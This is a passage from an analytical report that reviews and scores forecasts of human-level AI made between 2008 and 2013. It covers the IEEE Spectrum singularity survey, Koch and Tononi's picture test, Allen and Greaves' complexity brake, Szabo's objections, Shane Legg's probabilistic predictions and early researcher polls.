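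The evidence since 2012 is closer to one large key than to Aaronson's million little keys, because a single approach, machine learning, has worked on a surprising number of problems. Engineers have also needed many smaller techniques to make training stable and teach models to use tools, and machine learning does not work on everything. It needs plenty of examples or a quick way to score attempts. Text supplies the examples, and a computer can quickly check a proof or test a program. A robot learning to tidy a kitchen has far less of either, which may be why robots still lag so far behind.

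Most of this was public at the time. Lanier conceded in 2000 that speech recognition and translation had improved, and both later came to depend on statistics gathered from data. In 2009 three researchers at Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that a collection of a trillion words from the web, despite its errors, captures even very rare kinds of human behaviour. They wrote that it could be the basis of a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how ...".

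## Arguments from the complexity of brains and software, 2008 to 2012

Programmers doubted human-level AI because they could not see how to write it. Between 2008 and 2012, several scientists and engineers made the related argument that the brain, the only known example of general intelligence, was far too complex for anyone to understand, let alone match, within a few decades.

### Twelve opinions from June 2008

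In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Its editor Glenn Zorpette wrote in *Waiting for the Rapture* that the singularity would begin soon after engineers built a computer with greater-than-human intelligence. Machines would then design smarter machines, and each generation would take "weeks or days rather than decades or years".

IEEE Spectrum asked ten well-known people whether and when this would happen. The table gives their views, mostly from the comments in the magazine's *The Singularity* (2008), and those of Rodney Brooks and Vernor Vinge, who wrote longer articles.

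| Person | Background | View of a singularity | Reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker | Psychologist | "Never, ever" | Being able to picture a future is no evidence for it |
| Gordon Moore | Co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, "at least for a long time" | People have hands and bodies as well as intellect |
| T. J. Rodgers | Head of a chip company | Does not believe in it | We would have seen one by now |
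| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm Computing | Never, if it means runaway growth | Exponential growth uses up resources |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist | "Someday in the distant future" | Intelligence is more complex than enthusiasts think |
| Gordon Bell | Computer designer | Basically supports the idea | Has trouble seeing the steps that lead there |
| John Casti | Builder of social simulations | Scientifically sound | The only real issue is timing |
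| Jim Fruchterman | Engineer and social entrepreneur | Plausible | Futurists predict technology better than society |
| Eric Hahn | Software investor | An exciting problem | Educating people would achieve more |
| Esther Dyson | Technology investor | Interested in a different one | It will come from biology |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist at MIT | Not before 2030 | AI still needs fundamental breakthroughs |
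| Vernor Vinge | Computer scientist and novelist | By 2030 | Assumes no catastrophe |

Some of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Hawkins said that runaway growth in machine intelligence would never happen, but he was not a sceptic about human-level AI. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly.

By Zorpette's definition, there has been no singularity as of December 2026, since a new generation of AI models still takes months to produce. Pinker's answer has therefore been right so far, but his reasons now look weaker. He wrote that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems", which was fair for hand-written programs but much less so for the trained networks that followed.

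Moore admitted that he did not know why he felt sceptical. Unlike most of the others, he distinguished intellectual ability from physical ability. He doubted that machines would match human hands and bodies, even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans". Software has since moved far ahead of robotics, which is the pattern he described.

Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would come "in the next couple of centuries". If that means a 20% to 40% chance within 200 years, spread evenly, it implies a 2% to 5% chance by now. He later abandoned this view. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said AI might "very soon" be far more intelligent than people, and that his old beliefs were "being overturned".

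His earlier forecast also matched his wishes. He had said that rapid success would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep", according to *Hofstadter on AI*. Zorpette accused the enthusiasts of the opposite bias, saying they chose dates early enough to save themselves from dying. Neither bias shows that a forecast is wrong, but a reader in 2008 had reason to discount both sides a little.

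Brooks gave the most useful answer because he named the abilities that AI lacked. He said a true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. In 2026 AI has the language and most of the object recognition, and it does well on written tests of social understanding, but it lacks the dexterity. Brooks also expected machines to improve gradually, so that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". Progress so far looks more like that than like the explosion Zorpette described.

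In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised people who take exponential growth to its "logical conclusion" and treat the result as a forecast. One of his examples was the number of bits per minute that a person can send from brain to computer. Vinge conceded that using trends for outright forecasts "is asking for embarrassment", but in the same article he stood by his prediction of 2030.

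Some engineers were as confident as Vinge. *Will machines outsmart man?* (Grossman, November 2008) reported from a conference on the singularity, where Intel's technology chief, Justin Rattner, expected it before 2050. Peter Cochrane, a former head of research at the British telephone company BT, expected "a significant machine intelligence" in "the 2020 timeframe" and thought that by 2030 "it really should be game over". John McCarthy, however, called the whole idea "nonsense".

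Cochrane's prediction of 2020 was roughly right if GPT-3, released that year, counts as significant. But he thought machine intelligence depended almost entirely on the number of networked sensors, and GPT-3 had no sensors and learned from text. His success is therefore no evidence for his method of forecasting.

### Intelligence, consciousness and uploading

Much of the magazine's scepticism was about machine consciousness and mind uploading rather than intelligence. Zorpette said the conscious machine was central to every version of the singularity, and he was most scornful about uploading, the proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer so that the person can live on. But engineers could build a highly intelligent machine without making it conscious or being able to upload anybody.

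The science writer John Horgan devoted most of his article to showing that neuroscientists did not know how the brain works. The Nobel laureate Eric Kandel told him that no one had "the foggiest notion" of how the brain makes a conscious mind. Researchers had not even settled how neurons encode information. In a rate code, only the number of pulses matters, so 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing, but in a temporal code the timing matters too, so they can mean different things. Horgan concluded that the singularity was a religious vision.

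The brain's complexity is strong evidence against uploading, because anyone copying a particular mind must know which details of the brain to copy. *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) gave the example of a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped its wiring in 1986, but more than twenty years later nobody had a working model of its nervous system. By 2024 researchers had mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has around 600,000 times as many. Nobody has uploaded a person, and the sceptics' doubts on this point have held up.

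The same evidence is much weaker grounds for judging whether a machine can do intellectual work. The blog post *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008) argued that "Maybe" was the only rational answer to whether the singularity would come, because so much about the brain was unknown. Horgan's evidence supports that answer better than it supports his own conclusion.

The claim about consciousness is the hardest of these to score, because researchers have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists who had spent much of their careers studying it, proposed a test.

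### A test with pictures

Koch and Tononi worked from Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it has many possible states and works as a single whole. They measured this with Φ (phi), the information that a system generates beyond what its parts generate separately. A light sensor that is either on or off has a Φ of 1 bit. A camera chip with a million such sensors can be in any of 2^1,000,000 states, but each sensor works alone, so the chip as a whole has a Φ of zero.

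Nobody could calculate Φ for anything but very simple systems, so Koch and Tononi suggested an indirect test. A judge shows the machine a picture and asks for a concise description. Their example was a film still of a robbery in a liquor shop. The machine should:

- give the gist, which is that somebody is robbing a shop;
- say which objects are there and which are not, such as a getaway car;
- describe where things are in relation to each other;
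- explain causes, such as that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him.

The machine would count as being as conscious as a person only if a judge could not tell its answers from a person's, for this scene and any other. They wrote that "no machine or program comes close" and called image understanding one of AI's great unsolved problems.

They were right about 2008, and right that programs would "very soon" label thousands of common objects, which neural networks began to do reliably in 2012. But they thought such a program would not recognise a robbery unless a programmer had explicitly told it that a man, a gun and a terrified customer indicate one. Even then, they thought, it might mistake a child with a toy pistol for a robber.

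That prediction began to fail in 2014, when several groups trained neural networks to write captions. In *Show and Tell* (2014), Oriol Vinyals and three colleagues at Google connected a network that recognises images to one that produces sentences, and trained them on pictures that people had captioned. On one collection of pictures, their system scored 59 on a measure of how many of a caption's words also appear in captions written by people. The previous best score was 25, and people scored about 69.

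Scoring captions by matching words is generous. In a 2015 contest, judges thought people had written about 32% of the captions from Google's system, compared with 68% of the captions that people had actually written. Within seven years of Koch and Tononi's article, machines could describe ordinary photographs passably but still failed the article's test.

Koch and Tononi made the test harder in 2011. In Scientific American's *A Test for Consciousness*, they proposed asking a machine what is wrong with a picture, such as one with a potted plant where a keyboard should be. In another version, the tester would pick photographs at random from the web, black out the middle of each one, shuffle the left and right sides, and ask the machine to find the only pair that matched. They predicted that vision systems made of specialised modules would not notice that a giant banana beside a petrol station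 was out of place, and that answering every such question would take "countless dedicated software modules" that nobody could build in advance.

Current models have the abilities Koch and Tononi thought were missing, and nobody had to build the modules. In 2023 OpenAI asked its model GPT-4 what was unusual about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving taxi, and it explained the oddity. Current models can also describe the robbery scene and its causes. It is harder to say whether they have passed the test in full, because Koch and Tononi required human-level answers for every possible scene and never set a number of pictures or a pass mark.

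### What a pass shows about consciousness

In 2011 Koch and Tononi wrote that machines that passed the test would "share with us the gift of consciousness". Their own theory does not support this. In 2015 they wrote that a digital computer could behave exactly as we do and still experience next to nothing, because Φ depends on the machine's physical connections. By their theory, ordinary chips have the wrong kind of connections whatever program they run, so a model running on them can pass the test without being conscious.

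Koch and Tononi designed the test assuming that only a highly integrated machine could know what belongs in a picture. Ordinary computers gained that knowledge through training, so the assumption was false and the test was inconsistent with their theory.

People might also pass part of the test unconsciously. Scientific American's *Testing for Consciousness in Machines* mentions a nearly identical test that psychologists had used to study what the unconscious can do. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues hid pictures shown to one eye by flashing patterns at the other, and found that odd scenes reached awareness sooner than normal ones. This suggested that the brain had detected the oddity before the person was aware of the picture. A later team failed to reproduce the effect, which weakens this objection.

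Passing the test is thus evidence of visual understanding and a good deal of common knowledge, but it is almost no evidence about whether a machine has experiences. Koch came to treat intelligence and experience as separate questions. In *Proust among the Machines* (2019), he accepted that computers could approach human-level intelligence "within our lifetimes" and asked whether they would experience anything. Koch and Tononi's forecast about image understanding was too pessimistic, and their belief that machines will one day be conscious still cannot be scored.

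### The complexity brake

The best-known argument from the brain's complexity came from Paul Allen, who had founded Microsoft with Bill Gates, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2011, they replied to Kurzweil's date of 2045. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but denied that software would keep up. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument, people could get the software for human-level AI in only three ways:

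- by reaching a detailed scientific understanding of the brain;
- by duplicating a brain;
- by creating something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought Kurzweil's schedule, which required understanding the brain by 2045, would need a massive acceleration in research on "every facet of the human brain" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). They expected neuroscience to slow down instead, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this the complexity brake. Understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", they wrote (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

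Duplicating a brain would run into the same lack of knowledge, because a simulation has to reproduce what each part does. Against building an AI from scratch, they cited the field's record of programs that had detailed knowledge of one narrow field and failed outside it. A person who hears about a tightrope walker knows at once that the walker must have good balance, but no program could reliably infer this.

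They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. If they were 60% to 80% sure it would not happen by 2100, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the years until then, they gave it a 4% to 8% chance of happening by now. It has not happened, so they score very well, though their forecast has 74 years to go.

Language models now routinely draw inferences like the one in their tightrope walker example. One reader commenting on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that once AI could do this, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off". This forecast was more precise than it looked, because it tied the arrival of general ability to a small piece of common sense instead of to progress in neuroscience.

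### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring, because the design has to fit in the genome. Without its repetitions, the human genome comes to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed half of that to the brain. Trillions of connections can grow from such a short description only if the same patterns repeat many times.

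Critics of this argument point out that a genome is not a blueprint. It works only inside a cell, through chemistry that biologists do not fully understand, and a brain also needs years of experience. A short genome therefore does not make the brain easy to understand, but it does show that a short recipe can produce something very complicated. AI developers later relied on the same fact when they used short training code to produce language models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion learned parameters.

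The day after the article appeared, Cannon (2011) made a simpler objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that the singularity did not require understanding, because people could scan and simulate systems they did not understand. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but he expected AI developers to use scanned brains, and they used text instead.

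Kurzweil cited an example of software progress from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

### How fast algorithms improve

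Kurzweil had picked one of the best cases, which is weak evidence about algorithms in general. Later studies measured progress more widely. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at problems such as chess, factoring numbers and scheduling, and found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms. About half had improved little or not at all, while for problems of moderate size 30% to 43% had improved at least as much as hardware had.

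Researchers measure progress in AI software by how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. The image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the computing needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), used many more models and found a faster rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), did the same for language.

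| Task | Period | Time for the computing needed to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning problem | 1988–2003 | about 12 months |
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | from 2012 | 9 months (likely range 4 to 25) |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 8 months (likely range 5 to 14) |

AI algorithms therefore improved exponentially, and faster than chips, for more than a decade after Allen and Greaves wrote. This is the clearest failure in their article. The complexity brake should have slowed these researchers as the easy improvements ran out, but the figures up to 2023 show no sign of it.

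The figures only partly vindicate Kurzweil. They measure the computing needed to reach a fixed standard, and a tenfold drop in that amount does not make a program ten times more able. Progress was also less steady than a halving time suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, whereas the figures from Ho and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing.

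Allen and Greaves wrote that major breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule, and the transformer is an example. But its gains depended on ever larger computers, so the hardware improvements they thought insufficient also drove much of the progress in software.

### Szabo on the limits of machine learning

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, based his objection on the limits of machine learning rather than on the brain. He had worked extensively with machine learning, including programs that evolve solutions by trial and error, and he argued on his blog in 2011 that such methods can learn only as much as their practice environment can teach them. A program that evolves electric circuits needs a simulation to test whether each circuit works. Circuits are easy to simulate, but most of the world is not. By Szabo's count, John Koza, a pioneer of the method, had produced about twenty useful inventions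 in about twenty years, most of them circuits.

Szabo concluded that intelligence would not undergo runaway growth. He expected large improvements in tasks that people could simulate accurately and small ones elsewhere. This is one of the period's best predictions about where AI would be strong, because AI is now stronger in mathematics and software than in robotics.

Szabo was wrong about text. He wrote that people could feed Wikipedia to a computer, but that almost all of it would be "nearly meaningless" to the machine. He had generalised from the methods he knew best. An evolving program does need something to test its attempts against, but for a language model trained to predict the next word, the text itself supplies the right answer every time.

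He also thought that "general" intelligence might not exist, and that if it did, specialised machines would beat it in the market, just as specialised workers outproduce people who do everything themselves. Instead, companies now sell single models that translate, write software and answer legal questions, and these models have replaced many specialised programs. The comparison with workers fails because a person who studies law has less time to study chemistry, whereas a larger model can learn both.

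In the comments on his post, Szabo added that learning curves are usually logarithmic, so each further improvement takes several times as much effort. He was close to right. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that training a language model with ten times as much computing power reduced its prediction error by only about 11%. But companies paid for the tenfold increases, and small reductions in error brought large gains in what the models could do.

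### Building without understanding

Allen, Greaves, Horgan's neuroscientists and even Kurzweil all assumed that knowledge of the brain would be the main source of intelligent software, but they disagreed about how soon scientists would have that knowledge. Readers can now check the assumption against how developers built language models.

Brain research did contribute some ideas to AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on a simplified picture of real ones in 1943, and studies of the visual cortex inspired the layered networks that recognise images. In 2008, Koch and Tononi praised Tomaso Poggio's layered vision systems at MIT, though they complained that the systems did worse in California's brighter light than in New England.

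Most of the later steps drew little on neuroscience. The transformer was developed for machine translation. Developers adjust its parameters with backpropagation, which many neuroscientists doubt the brain uses in that form. The route that Allen and Greaves had called starting from scratch had always been available, because training did not require a theory of how people think.

The complexity brake does apply to the finished models. Researchers can explain only fragments of what happens inside them, much as neuroscientists can with brains. People have built larger models anyway. Allen and Greaves were probably right that people are slow to understand complex systems, and wrong that people have to understand a mind before they can build one that does intellectual work.

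The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) made a similar argument from evolution. It drew on a book by Eric Baum, who held that evolution had compressed an enormous amount of information into brains, and that AI would somehow have to reproduce this work. The blogger was confident that no machine would pass a strong Turing test in his lifetime. But a model can learn many of the results of that evolution from people's writing, without repeating the process.

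Defenders of the premise can still point out that the brain does some things much better than AI. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion pieces of words, roughly 150,000 times as many. If progress stalls because developers run out of text, or because robots cannot practise enough, finding out how a child learns from so little may become important after all.

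## Probability forecasts by AI researchers, 2006 to 2013

Shane Legg also expected neuroscience to help people build AI, but he gave probabilities with his dates, which few people did at the time. In 2009 he was a researcher at University College London and had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year. Several groups of researchers were surveyed about human-level AI between 2006 and 2013, and most of them expected it later than he did.

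### Legg's forecast and his reasons

By 2009, Legg had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He tried to be more precise in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His mode, or single most likely year, was still 2025. His mean was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036, and he predicted that sceptics would deny it when it did.

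He started from a graph of the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years. He expected the trend to continue for another decade, reaching about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and then 10²⁰ before 2030 even if it slowed a little. (A blog post called *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) misreported this as a prediction that such machines would be commonplace by 2020.) The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so his date was about two years too early. By the same measure, 10²⁰ before 2030 now looks unlikely. But the supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, and AI developers mostly use 16-bit or less. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 100,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 already had a rated peak of about 10²⁰.

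Legg concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold AI back much longer, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Moravec had allowed almost no time for finding them. Legg thought this was a separate problem, but that faster computers would make it easier because researchers could try more ideas and an algorithm would not have to be as efficient to be useful. He had also read a paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of one kind of deep neural network about a hundredfold. Three years later, researchers used two graphics cards to train the network that started the deep learning boom.

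His other reason was neuroscience. The brain, he wrote, looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and the part he thought scientists understood best was reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. In temporal difference learning, the version he had in mind, the learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the old estimate:

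V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets, the surprise, is how much better or worse things look than the learner expected. α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner can therefore improve its estimates at every step instead of waiting for the final result. Legg's supervisor, Peter Dayan, had helped show that dopamine neurons behave much like the surprise term. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he took its presence in the brain as a good hint that they were wrong. He argued that each such hint greatly reduces the number of designs a researcher has to consider.

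He was less hopeful about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and thought that neuroscientists working on it would be of little use to AI for at least five years. He expected machine learning to produce a substitute within ten years, using powerful models that learn to generate sequences, and he listed several candidate methods. He was roughly right about the kind of model and the timing, since language models learn to generate sequences and OpenAI's GPT-2 was doing this fairly well by 2019. He was wrong about the methods, which almost nobody uses now.

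In the comments, Carl Shulman questioned the 90%, arguing that people with similar knowledge disagreed about the date and that Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted the sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist with strong credentials in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that he did not think Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, would help much with AGI. Shulman's objection was good, because 18 years was a narrow range for an invention that nobody knew how to make, and Legg's answer to it was weak.

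### Rebuilding the distribution

On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that his forecast was a log-normal distribution with the same mode and mean, assuming that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time can't be negative and has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers define it, μ (the centre of the bell curve) and σ (its width):

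mode = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from 2009, the mode of Legg's lognormal distribution is 16 years and the mean is 19. The mean divided by the mode is e^(3σ²/2), so 3σ²/2 = ln(19/16) = 0.172, and σ is about 0.34. The median wait, e^μ, is then about 18 years, so Legg thought human-level AI was as likely to arrive before 2027 as after it.

| By the end of | Chance of human-level AI |
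|---|---|
| 2018 | 2% |
| 2020 | 7% |
| 2023 | 23% |
| 2026 | 44% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2030 | 68% |
| 2036 | 89% |

Legg never named a starting year, so 2009 is an assumption, but the choice makes little difference. Counting from 1999, when he first settled on 2025, gives 45% by the end of 2026, and counting from 2011 gives 43%.

The rebuilt distribution comes close to his published 90% range of 2018 to 2036 when measured by the shortest range that contains 90% of the probability, which statisticians often report. That range is 2018 to 2038. Because the distribution is lopsided, cutting off 5% at each end instead gives a later range, 2019 to 2040.

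His answers in a 2011 interview fit the rebuilt distribution less well. He gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the dates by which human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Those dates put five times as much probability before the end of 2018 as the rebuilt distribution does, and much more after 2036. He may have partly accepted Shulman's point, or he may just have been giving round numbers. A straight line between his first two dates gives 42% by the end of 2026, so the difference hardly matters for that date.

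If human-level AI has to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, it has not arrived, and Legg's Brier score so far is 0.19. For anyone who thinks today's models already qualify, his score is 0.31. Neither is impressive, because a forecast close to even odds can't score well on a single event. The next few years will be a much harder test, since Legg gave only an 11% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2036.

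### The proto-AGI of 2019

In the same 2011 post, Legg said he expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning by the end of 2019. He listed what it would be able to do, so readers can check each ability separately.

| Part of the prediction | What existed by the end of 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision, learnt | Neural networks that recognised and captioned photographs | Met |
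| Basic sound processing, learnt | Neural networks that transcribed speech | Met |
| Basic movement control, learnt | A robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube | Met |
| Basic language, learnt | GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs | Met |
| Solves a range of simple problems, some of them new | GPT-2 could attempt tasks it had not trained for, mostly badly | Partly met |
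| One system with all these abilities | None | Not met |

The prediction failed as he worded it, because he described a single system. If "I expect" means about 75%, his Brier score is 0.56. The first system to come close was DeepMind's own Gato, in May 2022, a neural network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but did not process sound.

Some readers have defended Legg's old post by arguing that nobody was trying very hard to combine these abilities, and that a determined team could have built something like Gato by 2019. They are probably right, which means Legg judged the technology better than his score suggests. But he predicted what he would see, and as DeepMind's chief scientist, he was in a position few could better to know whether anyone would build it.

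The interviewer in 2011 also asked Legg what milestone would show that human-level AI was within five years. He said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from the screen and transfer what it learnt between them. DeepMind spent years on this, and in 2020 its program Agent57 beat a standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, but it learnt each one from scratch. Language models became more general than any of the game-playing programs, mostly through training on text, so the milestone was a poor guide to which research to watch.

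### From human-level AGI to "minimal AGI"

Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI could do everything the human mind can, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. To count as minimal AGI, a system would have to pass a large collection of tests of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then have to search for months without finding anything it could not do.

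Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny the arrival of AGI. When Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Legg himself said it was too early to declare this, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). He did not think GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

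How far Legg's median date has moved depends on what he meant in 2009 by "roughly human level". If he meant something like minimal AGI, it has moved by a year at most in 17 years. If he meant full AGI, it has moved from about 2027 to the early 2030s. The report's definition of human-level AI is somewhere between the two, since most people's ordinary thinking does not include the work of a lawyer or an engineer.

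His 2026 estimate, a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, is also higher than his 2009 distribution implies. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that distribution gives only a 12% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2027 and a 23% chance by the end of 2028. Part of the gap may exist because minimal AGI is easier to reach than human-level AI, and the rest may be due to what he has seen of recent models.

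### How much credit Legg deserves

Gwern Branwen wrote in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. In Gwern's view, Legg's case rested half on Moore's law and half on enthusiasm for discoveries about the brain. DeepMind later abandoned most of the research those discoveries inspired, and biology had very little influence on the transformer.

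Legg said that he had learnt far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before, yet his most likely year was the same one he had chosen in 1999. What he learnt that year cannot have produced the date, though it may have made him more confident in it. The trend in computing is a more likely source, and it was also the part of his argument that held up best.

Gwern's verdict on the neuroscience was perhaps a little harsh, and it looks harsher now. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. The methods differ from those Legg described in the brain, but he was right to insist that reinforcement learning mattered when others told him it did not.

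Praise for Legg also involves some selection after the fact. When many people guess, somebody will be close, and Legg's guess probably gets more attention because he went on to co-found DeepMind. Tyler commented under the 2009 post that his own estimate from the year before agreed with Legg's "to the year". Legg's case is stronger than most because he published his odds and repeated them every year, but it's still one forecast about one event.

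### Polls of researchers, 2005 to 2011

Surveys reduce the risk of selecting only the forecasts that turned out to be right, because they count everyone's answer, but their results still depend on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes an early survey from 2005, in which 26 contributors to US reports on converging technologies gave a median of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The contributors had a professional interest in future technology, but most were not AI researchers.

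In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop. The organisers polled the audience using wireless voting devices. Among other questions, they asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

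| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

At an AI conference, 41% of the audience answered "never", though the wording of the question probably explains much of this result. The question echoed the 1955 proposal, which said that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Muehlhauser suggested in a comment, reported in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, that some people may have thought this included consciousness. He also thought that many of the voters were students.

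Answers to another question from the same day support his reading. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 14% of the 110 people who answered said never. Many in the audience evidently believed that a machine could think like a person but would still lack some aspect of human intelligence.

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who work directly on general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gives the robots C3PO and R2D2 as examples of the kind of system they had in mind. Eleven of the respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent institutes, and one was a patent attorney.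 AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are experts but are also likely to be unusually optimistic about dates.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives median dates for a machine passing a Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing the school exams that nine-year-olds take and 2045 for Nobel-level research. Language models could pass such exams by about 2023. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 are at least comparable with work that wins one. A group selected for optimism therefore expected both milestones to take longer than they did. The Turing test result is less clear, because machines have passed short versions but have not yet taken one as demanding as Kapor and Kurzweil's.

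The group was most wrong about the effect of funding. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), they moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report that the experts especially doubted the value of spending it on only a few approaches, and that most preferred to integrate many techniques. Companies have since spent far more than $100 billion, most of it on one approach, and AI has progressed faster than the group expected.

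Surveys at two conferences in 2011 gave similar results. Nearly half of 60 attendees at AGI-11 expected AGI before 2030 (AI Impacts, 2018). At an Oxford conference on machine intelligence, 35 respondents gave median dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes the Oxford results as coming from a small, self-selected group and proving nothing in particular.

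### The Müller–Bostrom survey

To get a broader sample, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, because they thought the phrase "human-level" put some people off. Each person gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming no major disruption to science, or ticked "never".

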